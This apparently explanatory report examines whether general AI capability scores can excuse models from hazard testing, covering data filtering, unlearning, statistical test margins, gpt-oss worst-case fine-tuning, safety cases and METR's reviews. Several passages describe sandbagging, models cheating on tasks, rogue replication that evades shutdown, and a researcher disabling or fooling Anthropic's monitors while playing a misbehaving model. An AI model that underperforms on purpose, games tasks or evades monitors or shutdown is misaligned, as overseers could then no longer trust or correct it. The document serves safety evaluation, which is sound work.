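Unlearning methods, which try to remove knowledge from a finished model, were much less durable than filtering. O'Brien and colleagues tested one called circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of hazardous material. At first, it did about as little damage to general results as filtering and lowered scores on the multiple-choice hazard questions slightly more. But the hazardous knowledge quickly came back after training on the same unrelated articles. The paper reports that people can consistently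 undo earlier methods of this kind within several hundred steps of further training.

So filtering produced models that lacked the knowledge, while circuit breaking mostly hid it. If a model has a high general score and a surprisingly low hazard score, its developer may have suppressed knowledge that a user can recover with a little training. The general score could then be a better guide to the danger than the hazard score.

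Filtering also has a limit, because the filtered models did well on questions about biological threats when O'Brien and colleagues gave them a passage containing the answer. A realist would expect this, since the models' general ability to read was intact. But the researchers had asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write questions that any non-expert could answer easily with the passage, so the test didn't show whether a filtered model could use what it read to solve a new problem. The researchers also point out that a model that has to look everything up may offer limited uplift, because the user could run the same search.

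The models in these experiments were small, and the unfiltered one got only about half of the original WMDP biology questions right. A much more capable model might work out some of the missing facts from the ordinary biology it had read.

### Only one kind of exception refutes the claim

The filtered models are not counterexamples to the inability argument, which claims that a model with a low general score lacks the hazardous skill. That claim is compatible with the filtered models, which have decent general scores and little hazardous knowledge, and with a leading model that fails to help novices in a laboratory. Only a model with a low general score and a high level of the hazardous skill would refute the argument.

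The filtered models show that general ability and hazardous knowledge can vary separately. This weakens one reason for trusting the inability argument, which is that the two have almost always risen together. But keeping knowledge out of a capable model may be much easier than building a dangerous skill into a weak one. Attempts to retrain the filtered models give the inability argument a little support, because 305 million tokens of specialist text did not quickly make up for the missing knowledge. However, that is less than 0.1% of their original training data, and someone determined to build a specialist model could use far more.

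### Models that only know biology

Some models have strong biological abilities and almost no general ones. Evo 2 was trained on about nine trillion letters of DNA from all kinds of life. It predicts the effects of mutations and generates new genetic sequences, but it could not pass a mathematics exam. Chan and colleagues report that researchers used Evo and Evo 2 to design complete genomes for phages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. They report that 16 of the designs worked in the laboratory. Later work found that Evo 2 could produce working phages only if they stayed close to known ones. No published study has yet shown AI designing a new human pathogen from start to finish.

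A case from chemistry comes closer to a counterexample. Researchers repurposed a drug-discovery model and within hours had a list of tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules, including known agents. Whether this counts as a counterexample depends on how the hazardous skill is defined. The model was very good at proposing toxic molecules despite having almost no general ability, but it had very little ability to cause harm with them, because somebody would still have to choose a molecule, make it and use it.

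The same is true of chatbots, though, and developers worry about them because of what they add to a person's abilities. A design model probably adds nothing for a novice, who would not know what to do with a genetic sequence, but it could supply exactly what a trained specialist lacked. An inability claim that covers all AI models and all users is therefore hard to defend.

Defenders of the claim that biological uplift follows general scores can reply that nobody meant it to cover specialised biological models. Evo 2, for example, can't get an ECI score at all, because its results on the index's benchmarks would not be informative. Restricting the claim to general-purpose language models is reasonable, as long as the restriction is explicit and developers assess biological models separately. The Frontier Model Forum's exception for specialised models is a step towards this. But many biological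 models are available to anyone. In one survey that Chan and colleagues cite, 61.5% of the tools that the surveyors classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source.

Filtering training data gives these models some protection too, but further training can weaken it. Evo 2's developers left out the genomes of viruses known to infect people. Other researchers later trained it on 110 such viruses, and it acquired a modest ability to recognise immune-evading variants of the COVID-19 virus.

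The restriction is also hard to apply to systems that are partly general and partly specialised. Hong and colleagues mention Biomni Lab, a newer biology-specific system whose specialised training greatly reduces errors in writing laboratory protocols and analysing genetic sequences. The models in their trial often got these tasks wrong. A modest language model with similar training is the most likely kind of system to combine a low general score with real biological uplift. The trial did not include one, so its estimate is little evidence of how much such a model would help. A language model's general score also leaves out the tools it can use. If it can run a biological design model and explain the output, a user gets the abilities of both models, but the score reflects only those of the language model.

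## How far below the danger threshold must a score lie?

A low general score can justify skipping a hazard test only if it is far enough below the danger threshold. The gap has to cover how much a hazardous skill can exceed what the score predicts, plus how much users can improve the skill after the developer has calculated the score. Nobody has the data to determine the right gap for a real hazard, but a simple example shows what it depends on.

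### The chance of a surprise

Suppose we measure general ability, g, and a hazardous skill, h, in standard deviations above or below the average model. The simplest way to relate them is

h = Lg + √(1 − L²) × e

where L is the skill's loading and e is a residual that has nothing to do with g. The residual follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the square root keeps the standard deviation of h at 1 as well.

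Suppose a model is at g = 1 and the danger threshold is at h = 2. If the loading is 0.9, the model's expected skill is 0.9, with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.81), or 0.436. The threshold is 1.1 above the expected skill, or 2.52 standard deviations, so the model has about a 0.6% chance of exceeding it. If the loading is only 0.7, the expected skill falls to 0.7, but the standard deviation grows to 0.714. The threshold is then only 1.82 standard deviations above the expected skill, and the chance rises to 3.4%.

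Developers usually worry about more than one skill. If each of ten untested skills has a chance p of exceeding its threshold and their residuals are independent, the chance that at least one exceeds its threshold is 1 − (1 − p)^10. That is about 6% with a loading of 0.9 and 29% with a loading of 0.7.

| General ability | One skill, L = 0.9 | Ten skills, L = 0.9 | One skill, L = 0.7 | Ten skills, L = 0.7 |
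|---|---|---|---|---|
| g = 0 | 0.0002% | 0.002% | 0.26% | 2.5% |
| g = 1 | 0.6% | 6% | 3.4% | 29% |
| g = 1.5 | 6.8% | 51% | 9.2% | 62% |

Moving from g = 1 to g = 1.5 makes the risk for a single skill almost 12 times as large if the loading is 0.9, but less than three times as large if it is 0.7. With a high loading, a very low score is strong evidence that the model lacks the skill, but this evidence weakens quickly as the score rises. At g = 2, the higher loading gives the higher risk (32% against 20%), because a high score is then stronger evidence that the model has the skill.

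The residuals of real skills are probably not independent. If all ten skills are types of hacking, a model that is surprisingly good at one will tend to be surprisingly good at the others too. If the residuals were identical, the chance of any surprise would fall back to 0.6% or 3.4%, but a model that crossed one threshold would cross all ten.

A rule that covers many models needs a lower chance of error per model than a decision about one. A regulator who exempted 100 models at g = 1 from testing for a skill with a loading of 0.7 should expect three or four of them to be over the threshold.

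### What the example assumes away

We knew the loading in the example, but nobody knows it for an untested skill. This uncertainty matters most for the models that look safest. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 90% chance that the loading is 0.9 and a 10% chance that it is 0.5. For a model at g = 0, a loading of 0.9 implies a risk of about one in 450,000, while a loading of 0.5 implies about one in 100. Weighting the two risks by their probabilities gives about one in 1,000. Almost all of that risk comes from the possibility that the loading is 0.5, and a lower general score does little to remove it.

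The residuals might also have heavier tails than a bell curve, which would make extreme surprises more common. Under a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, scaled to the same standard deviation, the risk at g = 1 with a loading of 0.9 roughly doubles, from 0.6% to 1.1%. At g = 0 it rises about 900-fold, from 0.0002% to 0.2%. Researchers would need to test many models to tell the two curves apart, because the evidence lies in the rare cases where a weak model turns out to be very good at something.

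Finally, the example treats the new model as a random draw from the same population as the models used to establish the relation, which a specialised model is not. If narrow training adds one standard deviation to the hazardous skill of the model at g = 1, its chance of exceeding the threshold rises from 0.6% to 41%, even if its general score stays the same. The Qwen coding models' mathematics results suggest that shifts like this are realistic.

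### How much does a direct test prove?

A direct test avoids all three problems because it doesn't require knowing the loading. But even many failures don't show that a model's success rate is zero. If a model succeeds with probability p on each attempt, the chance that it fails n independent attempts is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives a 95% upper bound on p of 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n when n is large. At that confidence level, 100 failures with no successes rule out success rates above about 3%, and 300 rule out rates above about 1%.

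An attacker may get many attempts too. If the true success rate equals the evaluator's upper bound and the attacker tries as many times as the evaluator did, the attacker has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. To be confident that an attacker with 100 attempts has at most a 1% chance of success, the evaluator would need about 30,000 failures. How many attempts an attacker can make depends on the hazard. Someone searching open-source code for flaws can let a model try thousands of times at little risk, but someone working with a pathogen or attacking a guarded network can't.

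*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates how little we can learn about rare harms from a clean record. Suppose a model produces a harmful output either once in 1,000 trials or once in 2,000, and we initially think the two rates equally likely. After 520 trials without a harmful output, the probability of the higher rate falls only from 50% to about 44%. A single harmful output in those 520 trials would raise it to about 61%.

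*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, apparently a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026) turns this reasoning into a formal test. The evaluator chooses a success rate that would be dangerous, p₀, and first assumes that the model reaches it. The evaluator may declare the capability absent only if the results would be very unlikely at that rate. With p₀ at 1% and the usual 5% significance level, this takes 299 trials without a success.

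Such a test can also fail a safe model. If the true rate is 0.1%, a tenth of the dangerous rate, the model still has a 26% chance of at least one success in 299 trials. Allowing a few successes would fix this but require more trials. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi use a sequential test, in which the evaluator checks the evidence as it arrives and stops once it is strong enough. When the capability is absent, this takes up to 40% fewer trials on average.

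Testing several skills requires still more trials for each one. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi use two standard corrections for this. The simpler one, Bonferroni's, divides the permitted error by the number of skills. With ten skills, the permitted error for each is 0.5%, so each needs 528 trials without a success instead of 299. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their methods to published evaluations and found that several widely cited reports that a capability was absent had too few trials to support the policy claims attached to them.

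In contrast, *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), a paper on measuring uplift, warns that strict corrections such as Bonferroni's can hide real risks. The two papers are compatible because they concern tests with different starting assumptions. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi presume danger, so a stricter standard makes it harder to call a model safe. In an ordinary uplift trial, the starting assumption is that the model makes no difference, and a stricter standard makes it harder to detect one. Using a correction from one kind of study in the other therefore makes researchers more likely to miss a real danger.

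*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* also recommends that uplift trials have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would be worrying. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial had a far lower chance of detecting even a doubling in the odds of success. When a trial finds no significant difference, the paper recommends an equivalence test, which checks whether the effect lies within limits that the researchers set in advance. Hong and colleagues' trial would have failed such a test if the upper limit for the ratio of success rates had been 2, because its interval for that ratio extended above 2.

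These calculations assume that the trials are independent and resemble the task we care about. Thirty attempts at each of ten challenges are not 300 independent trials, because a model that fails a challenge once will probably keep failing it. In *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, Wu, Sima and Szpankowski study when results on some tasks can support a guarantee about a family of tasks. For a model that has to work in several environments, they find the number of tests needed depends on a measure of how far apart the environments are. No number of trials on one set of hacking puzzles would make up for never testing an attack on a real network.

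Even so, a modest direct test can provide more reassurance than a much lower general score. In the earlier example, a model at g = 1 with a loading of 0.7 had a 3.4% chance of exceeding the threshold. Suppose a model over the threshold would succeed on 5% of attempts at a hazard test, and a model below it would always fail. If our model fails 60 independent attempts, the chance that it is over the threshold falls to about 0.16%. For the general score alone to give the same reassurance, it would have to be about g = −0.1, more than a standard deviation lower.

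### What people can add after the score

A score describes a model with particular prompts, tools and computing budgets, and users can change all three. GPT-4 Turbo's gain on CyberSecEval 2 may be the largest on record for a hacking benchmark. According to *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Project Naptime's better scaffolding (the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps) raised the model's success rate on buffer overflows from 5% to 71% with a single attempt, and to 100% with several. By Epoch's formula with a slope of 0.15, the rise from 5% to 71% corresponds to about 26 index points.

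This was an old model with a poor initial setup, so the result shows how badly evaluators can underestimate a model rather than how much better tools usually add. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) provides more typical figures. The team, mostly from the UK AI Security Institute, gave recent models far larger token budgets than benchmarks normally allow, summarised old parts of the transcript so the models could keep going, and let them submit answers repeatedly.

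| Benchmark | Usual budget | Larger budget | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 tokens | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench (work at a command line) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |

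Software engineering scores improved least, partly because evaluators already give models generous budgets for those tasks. But on a set of 71 hacking challenges, the scores of all ten models tested were still rising at the limit of 50 million tokens, so the scores at that limit understate what those models can do.

Repeated submission raised scores by 6 to 17 points on every benchmark where McFadyen and colleagues could measure its effect. On Humanity's Last Exam, it added 25 points if the model learned whether each answer was right and only 9 if it didn't. Attackers often get this feedback without extra effort, since an exploit either works or fails. But a novice growing a virus may wait days to learn that something went wrong, and may still not know the cause.

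Newer models gained more from larger budgets. On FrontierMath, the two oldest of the six models stopped improving earlier than the others, while newer models used large budgets to solve harder problems and solve them more reliably. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest model to attempt AISI's 32-step network attack in this study, also levelled off, apparently because the rest of the attack was beyond it. This slightly supports the inability argument, because a weak model may have less hidden ability for a large budget to bring out. But Sonnet 4.5 was a leading model in September 2025, so the study provides no direct evidence about the really weak models that developers would most like to exempt from testing.

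Fine-tuning can do more than a larger budget because it changes the model. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) reports that fine-tuning closed 25% to 39% of the gap between four weaker open models and a frontier model on tasks related to chemical weapons. The smallest model gained the least.

Developers seldom measure such gains before release. In *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, a former OpenAI employee complained that only OpenAI had committed to testing versions specially trained for a dangerous task, and that there was limited evidence it was doing so.

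### OpenAI's attempt at the worst case

OpenAI did run such a test before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. Because these models are open-weight, anyone can download them and train them further, and OpenAI can't withdraw them. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and millions of dollars' worth of computing power, who could retrain a model like gpt-oss but not build one from scratch.

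They first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and scores on general benchmarks such as GPQA held up. For biology, they then trained it to answer relevant questions and use a web browser. They added extra material on finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, the task on which it was furthest behind human experts. For hacking, they trained it on 264 challenges from public competitions.

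Retraining improved the biology results substantially. On one set of long questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained model beat the human experts' baseline. Much of that gain came from removing the refusals, since the model could already answer many of the questions. Even after the targeted training, the model remained worse than the experts at finding mistakes in protocols.

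Training the model for hacking raised its results on professional-level challenges only slightly, within the margin of error, and the model failed every time on simulated networks unless it received hints. Wallace and colleagues also tried other methods, such as training on successful attempts by a stronger model and choosing the best of several possible next steps, but none added more than four percentage points. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve 75% of them.

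The explanation of the model's failures is good evidence for the realist. Most of its mistakes had nothing to do with security. It managed time badly, misused tools and gave up on promising approaches too early, even though its developers had already trained it extensively in these skills. Specialised training could not make up for weaknesses in general agentic ability. If the inability argument is right, we should expect this behaviour from a capable but not outstanding model, at least in hacking.

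The margin appears smaller in biology. OpenAI's danger threshold, which it calls "High" capability, is the point at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisory group judged the retrained model to be below the threshold in both domains. The main argument was a comparison with o3, which OpenAI had also placed below the threshold and which did better on nearly all of OpenAI's own tests. But on four outside biology tests, the retrained model performed about as well as o3. OpenAI had already treated ChatGPT Agent, released in July 2025, as having crossed the biological threshold. An open model that matches o3 may be below the threshold, but it is probably close to it.

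Wallace and colleagues list several reasons why they might have missed the worst case. Their training sets were small and contained no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. They used simple tools, although other researchers have found that more elaborate scaffolding helps. They didn't put back the dangerous biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. They had some evidence that this mattered little, because gpt-oss did about as well on biology as a similar OpenAI model trained on about twice as much of some biological data.

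Another reason not to apply the small gain in hacking to every model is that OpenAI had already put gpt-oss through extensive reinforcement learning, so little may have been left to gain. A model with the same general score but less of this training might improve more, and evaluators could not tell this from its score.

### Setting a margin

These quantities can go into one formula. Let T be the danger threshold and E the most that people could add to the skill after scoring, both in standard deviations of the hazardous skill. Let z be the number of spreads that gives an acceptable chance of a surprise. An ordinary model reaches the threshold, on average, at a general ability of T/L. A model has to be below that point by at least

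margin = (E + z√(1 − L²)) / L

To use it, a developer would take these steps:

1. Place the danger threshold on a scale of the hazardous skill, using results from models or people known to be near it.
2. Choose an acceptable chance of error and divide it among the untested skills. A 1% chance across ten skills leaves 0.1% for each, which makes z about 3.09.
3. Estimate the loading from other models' results, including weak and specialised models, and use the low end of the plausible range. For hacking, differences between the Cyber ECI and general scores are a place to start.
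4. Measure E by giving some earlier models with similar scores the best available tools, large budgets and training for the hazard. Remove refusals first.
5. Calculate the margin, and test every model that falls inside it.

With a threshold of T = 2 and a later gain of E = 0.5, the margins are as follows. The last column assumes that models' general ability follows a bell curve.

| Loading | Margin | Highest g excused | Share of models excused |
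|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.05 | 0.17 | 57% |
| 0.8 | 2.94 | −0.44 | 33% |
| 0.7 | 3.87 | −1.01 | 16% |
| 0.5 | 6.35 | −2.35 | 1% |

If a skill follows the general score very closely, the developer can excuse more than half of all models from testing. With a loading of 0.5, which would still be a respectable correlation in psychology, it can excuse almost none. To rely on a loading of 0.9, the developer would need that figure to be the low end of the range, not just the best estimate. Even then, the heavier-tailed t distribution used earlier would raise z from 3.09 to 5.9 and the margin for a loading of 0.9 from 2.05 to 3.4.

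If one standard deviation is worth 15 points on the ECI, the narrowest margin in the table is about 31 points, which is more than the 24 points between GPT-5 and the current record. So even if today's best model were exactly at some danger threshold, the developer would still have to test a model as weak as GPT-5. Error in the general score widens the margin slightly, but for models with many benchmark results this error is small compared with the residual.

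The EU code specifies a "sufficiently wide" margin without giving a number. Under the formula, the same number of index points could be ample for one hazard and far too little for another, which may be why the code's drafters hesitated to choose a figure. If nobody has tested the skill in any model, the developer has to guess T, L and E, and the formula can only show what follows from those guesses. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* also warns that a model might deliberately underperform on tests, which no estimate of ordinary elicitation gains would cover.

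As models improve, their scores get closer to the threshold, but the required margin doesn't shrink. At Anthropic's trend of 13.6 index points a year, a developer's models would gain 31 points in a little over two years. The required margin may even grow in that time, because newer models get more out of large budgets, which raises E.

The same mistake also matters more near the threshold. With a loading of 0.9, an overlooked later gain of half a standard deviation raises the risk at g = 0 from 0.0002% to 0.03%, which a developer could probably accept. The same gain raises the risk from 0.6% to 8% at g = 1, and from 7% to 37% at g = 1.5.

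This is why the Frontier Model Forum accepts modest improvements without deeper testing only when a model is so far from a threshold that even a large measurement error would not bring it close. It notes that many developers may decide in advance how large an improvement, or how much elapsed time, will trigger a fuller assessment. It also suggests leaving room for better elicitation techniques and treating results as valid for a limited period. The same should apply to a model that a developer has excused from deeper testing because of its general score. The score may stay fixed for years while tools improve and people share specialised versions, so a model that was far enough below the threshold at release can later be too close to it, even if its developer changes nothing.

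## How much can a general score carry in a safety case?

A general score far below a danger threshold is only one piece of evidence. A developer who wants to release a model also has to explain which harms the evidence rules out, for which users, and why that evidence is sufficient. The developer can do this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. The nuclear, aviation and railway industries have used safety cases for years, and some AI developers have said they want to adopt them.

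### Claims, arguments and evidence

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) sketch a safety case for hacking in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. They break a broad claim into narrower ones until each is specific enough for evidence to support it directly. When they split a claim into parts, they need a side-claim that the parts cover everything. They sometimes replace a claim with a similar one that is easier to check, which requires a side-claim that the replacement is representative. They also list "defeaters", reasons the argument might fail despite the evidence.

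Their template is for an inability argument. A developer could instead argue that safeguards would stop the model from causing harm, or that the model would behave well even if it could cause harm. Goemans and colleagues chose inability because it is the simplest and best understood of these arguments, and because developers at the time largely relied on it, whether or not they said so. In simplified form, their argument has four claims:

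1. The model poses no unacceptable hacking risk if the developer releases it.
2. It cannot raise a technical non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice at finding or exploiting flaws in critical infrastructure.
3. With the model's help, the non-expert would score below an apprentice's level on two sets of hacking challenges, one for finding flaws and one for exploiting them.
4. The evaluators measured this properly and brought out the most the model can do.

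The second claim covers only one example scenario, and a real case would cover several. Goemans and colleagues recommend testing at least the scenarios that need the least sophisticated skills, because a model that can't enable those is unlikely to enable anything worse.

A general score could replace the hacking results in the third claim. Goemans and colleagues define a proxy task as one that evaluators can run and whose results correlate with the dangerous capability, and many general benchmarks would meet that definition. But they also require that if a model fails to reach the pass mark, the scenario is of no concern. To set the pass mark, evaluators need to know how well non-experts and apprentices do on the same tasks without the model. Nobody knows a cybersecurity apprentice's ECI, and no single index can rank both people and models correctly. A developer could instead use models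 known to be near the threshold as reference points, but someone would first have to run hazard tests on those models.

The score is more useful for checking the fourth claim. Evaluators might put too little effort into elicitation, or the model might deliberately do badly (sandbagging). Goemans and colleagues suggest fine-tuning the model on successful examples, which a sandbagging model could resist only if its capabilities had jumped suddenly. They add that tracking how a family of models improves with scale offers some evidence against such a jump; a general score is well suited to this tracking. If a new model's general score is ten points higher than its predecessor's but its hacking results are worse, evaluators should find out why before relying on those results.

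The template has no tests for new kinds of attack, since nobody can write a test for an attack they haven't thought of. The developer instead promises to monitor how people use the model, revise the safety case when something new appears, and take the model offline in an emergency, though this last step would do little for an open-weight model. A low general score could add some reassurance, because a weak model is presumably less likely to invent an attack, but nobody can check how well the score predicts this.

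A safety case is also stronger when a general score supports a hazard test than when the case relies on the score alone. Suppose there is a 95% chance that the developer has chosen the right scenarios. If so, there is an 81% chance that the hazard test is sound and a 70% chance that the general score is a good guide to the hazard. An argument from the test alone then has a 0.95 × 0.81, or 77%, chance of being sound, and an argument from the score alone has a 0.95 × 0.7, or 67%, chance. If the test and the score fail independently when the scenarios are right, the chance that at least one argument is sound is 0.95 × (1 − 0.19 × 0.3), or 90%. The real gain would be smaller, because a model that underperformed on everything would undermine both arguments.

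### METR's argument from time horizons

METR has based an inability argument about two OpenAI models mainly on a capability measurement. In August 2025, it concluded that GPT-5, and models OpenAI might develop from it in small steps, were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating AI research or through rogue replication. METR defines automating AI research as speeding up researchers more than tenfold or otherwise causing a rapid intelligence explosion. In rogue replication, an AI system acquires the resources it needs to run independently of people and evades attempts to shut it down.

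In November 2025, METR made the same argument for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and extended it to anything OpenAI might develop in the following six months. It has four main premises:

1. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max fits the existing trend in time horizons.
2. If the trend continues, the time horizon of OpenAI's models will stay below 20 hours for six months.
3. Models do worse on messy real-world work than on METR's tasks.
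4. Models with a horizon below 20 hours are unlikely to automate AI research or replicate on their own.

Conclusion: unless the trend breaks, the risk from either threat is very low for six months.

The first premise rests on 170 tasks, mostly in software, for which METR had estimates of how long skilled people take. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. GPT-5's was 2 hours 17 minutes. At an 80% success rate, the horizons fall to about 30 minutes (interval 9 to 80 minutes) for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and 26 minutes for GPT-5.

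For the second premise, METR repeatedly resampled its data to get many plausible combinations of current horizon and growth rate. It assumed that OpenAI might have had an equally capable model internally 60 days earlier, and projected each combination forward. In 97.5% of the projections, the horizon in April 2026 was at most 13 hours 25 minutes. METR raised this bound to 20 hours to allow for other reasonable ways of doing the calculation.

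METR also looked for ways it might have underestimated the model. Removing seven faulty tasks raised the horizon to 3 hours 28 minutes, and counting the model's cheating runs as successes raised it to 3 hours 50 minutes, both far below 20 hours. The model appeared to perform worse with two other sets of tools.

The argument also depended on assurances that METR couldn't get from testing. OpenAI told METR that it had not suppressed relevant capabilities, had not directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning, and had shared any elicitation method known to improve performance drastically. METR did not verify these statements, and OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve METR's report. A developer relying on a general score would need similar assurances, because a score can't show whether somebody has suppressed a skill.

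A time horizon is better evidence here than a general index because it is narrower. METR's tasks include AI research and cybersecurity, so they directly test some of the work involved in the first threat. They are less like rogue replication, which would require a model to earn money and avoid fraud investigators, so METR relies more on the third premise for that threat. It points out that models able to solve hour-long programming problems have also made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine. METR did not assess biological weapons or other misuse, and a software time horizon would have been poor evidence about them.

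Someone could try to make the same argument from the ECI. GPT-5 has a score of 150, and by Epoch's rule of thumb the time horizon doubles with every five points, so a 20-hour horizon would correspond to a score of about 166. But a model whose software skills were five points ahead of its general score would have twice the horizon expected from that score. METR instead checked the time horizon against other benchmarks, which also showed a mild improvement over GPT-5. This made it less likely that the time horizon was a serious underestimate.

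The fourth premise depends most on judgement. METR reasons that a tenfold speed-up would require almost complete automation of engineering, because checking and understanding AI-written code probably takes more than 10% of the time it would take to write it, at least in some areas. If checking takes 15% of that time, a model that wrote code instantly could speed up the work by at most 1 / 0.15, or about 6.7 times. This limit no longer applies once people trust a model enough to stop checking its code.

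### How the argument aged

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks, and that horizons double about every 3.6 months. At that rate, a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes grows to about 8.6 hours in six months, well within METR's 20-hour bound. The top of the original interval grows to 18.5 hours, only just within the bound. If the two sets of tasks are comparable, METR's bound was therefore reasonable but not very cautious. It would also not have held for long, since a model starting at 2 hours 42 minutes passes 20 hours after about ten months.

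There is some evidence that METR was right about the fourth premise too. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's finding that Anthropic's capabilities have recently advanced about twice as fast as before (interval 1.3 to 3 times), probably mostly because AI is helping with the research. This suggests that models with horizons of around 20 hours have not yet caused an explosion, although the rate of progress is a different measure from a tenfold speed-up of researchers.

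That finding drew partly on the ECI. A general score is good evidence for this purpose because automated AI research would make general capability grow faster. But the faster growth would appear only after the automation had begun, which is too late for a safety case arguing that the model can't automate AI research.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July 2026 was low, but thinks those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Outsiders can check little of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative for its conclusions about risk, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). By contrast, anyone can recalculate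 general scores for public models. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, complains that AI companies don't make structured claims about risk that others can cleanly verify or falsify. A stated relation between a general score and a hazard would be such a claim.

### When inability is the main reason for safety

Capability measurements can make up for a weak safety case. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, and relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR (2026) thought the survey was weak evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion on that evidence alone, but accepted it because later evidence, including METR's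 own evaluations, indicated that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research in key fields.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) also covers misalignment, the danger that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. Anthropic first claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, then argues that they are unlikely to be severely misaligned and that safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm if they were. It acknowledges as a limitation that capabilities and behaviour might change suddenly with scale.

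In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agree, as a best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and call the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They are not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk, and examples missing from the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it appeared.

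"Limited" here means limited compared with what the harm requires, not compared with other models, since Anthropic's models were among the best in the world. This reason for safety will fail as models improve. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of being capable of a particular catastrophe, a 10% chance of attempting it if capable, and a 30% chance of getting past the safeguards. The risk is the product of these, 0.06%. If a later model has a 60% chance of being capable and nothing else changes, the risk is 1.8%, or 30 times as high.

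The safeguards may become less effective as models improve, because some of them also depend on what models can't do. A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled its monitors with modest effort. METR (2026) concluded that current models would find this very hard, because monitors that also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have caught the researcher almost immediately. A model that could plan such an attack without writing its plans down might succeed. If the chance of getting past the safeguards doubled to 60%, the risk would rise to 3.6%. A gain in general ability can therefore weaken several parts of a safety case at once, so a developer needs to strengthen the other parts before the inability argument fails.

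### Which mistake costs more?

A developer who ignores general scores will test many harmless models, which wastes money and experts' time and may delay a useful product. Relying on the scores will sometimes lead a developer to clear a dangerous model, which is a worse mistake because it could contribute to mass deaths.

We can compare the two with a simple rule. Let p be the chance that a model is over the danger threshold, H the expected harm if it is and the developer releases it untested, s the chance that a test would prevent that harm, and K the cost of the test. Testing is worthwhile if

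p × s × H > K

If a thorough test costs $200,000 and would prevent the harm 80% of the time, and the expected harm is $100 million, the developer should run the test when p is above 0.25%. For a model one standard deviation above average in general ability, and a hazardous skill with a loading of 0.9, the earlier estimate of p was 0.6%, so the test is worthwhile. For an average model, the estimate was 0.0002%, so the test would prevent less than $200 of expected harm.

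The case for skipping the test is weaker if the loading is uncertain. A 10% chance that the loading was only 0.5 raised the average model's risk to about one in 1,000. The thorough test still isn't worthwhile at that risk, because it would prevent only $80,000 of expected harm. But a $5,000 automated test would be worthwhile even if it prevented the harm only a tenth of the time. If the harm were expected to be $10 billion, the thorough test would be worthwhile for any model with a risk above 0.0025%.

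The rule assumes that whoever decides on the test counts all the harm. A developer pays for the test, but other people would suffer most of the harm from skipping it. If the developer counted only 1% of the $100 million, it would run the thorough test only on models with at least a 25% chance of being over the threshold. This is a good reason for a regulator to set the cut-off.

Limited testing capacity is the best argument for using general scores. Suppose evaluators can thoroughly test only ten of 100 models. The ten with the highest general scores each have a 5% chance of being dangerous, and the other 90 have a 0.1% chance. The expected number of dangerous models is 0.59, and testing the top ten covers 0.5 of them, or about 85% of the risk. Testing ten models chosen at random would cover only 10% on average.

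A general score also makes it harder to choose convenient tests. Goemans and colleagues warn that evaluators may have an incentive to pick tasks on which a model does badly, so that the developer can release it. A developer has much less control over an index that an outside organisation compiles from dozens of benchmarks.

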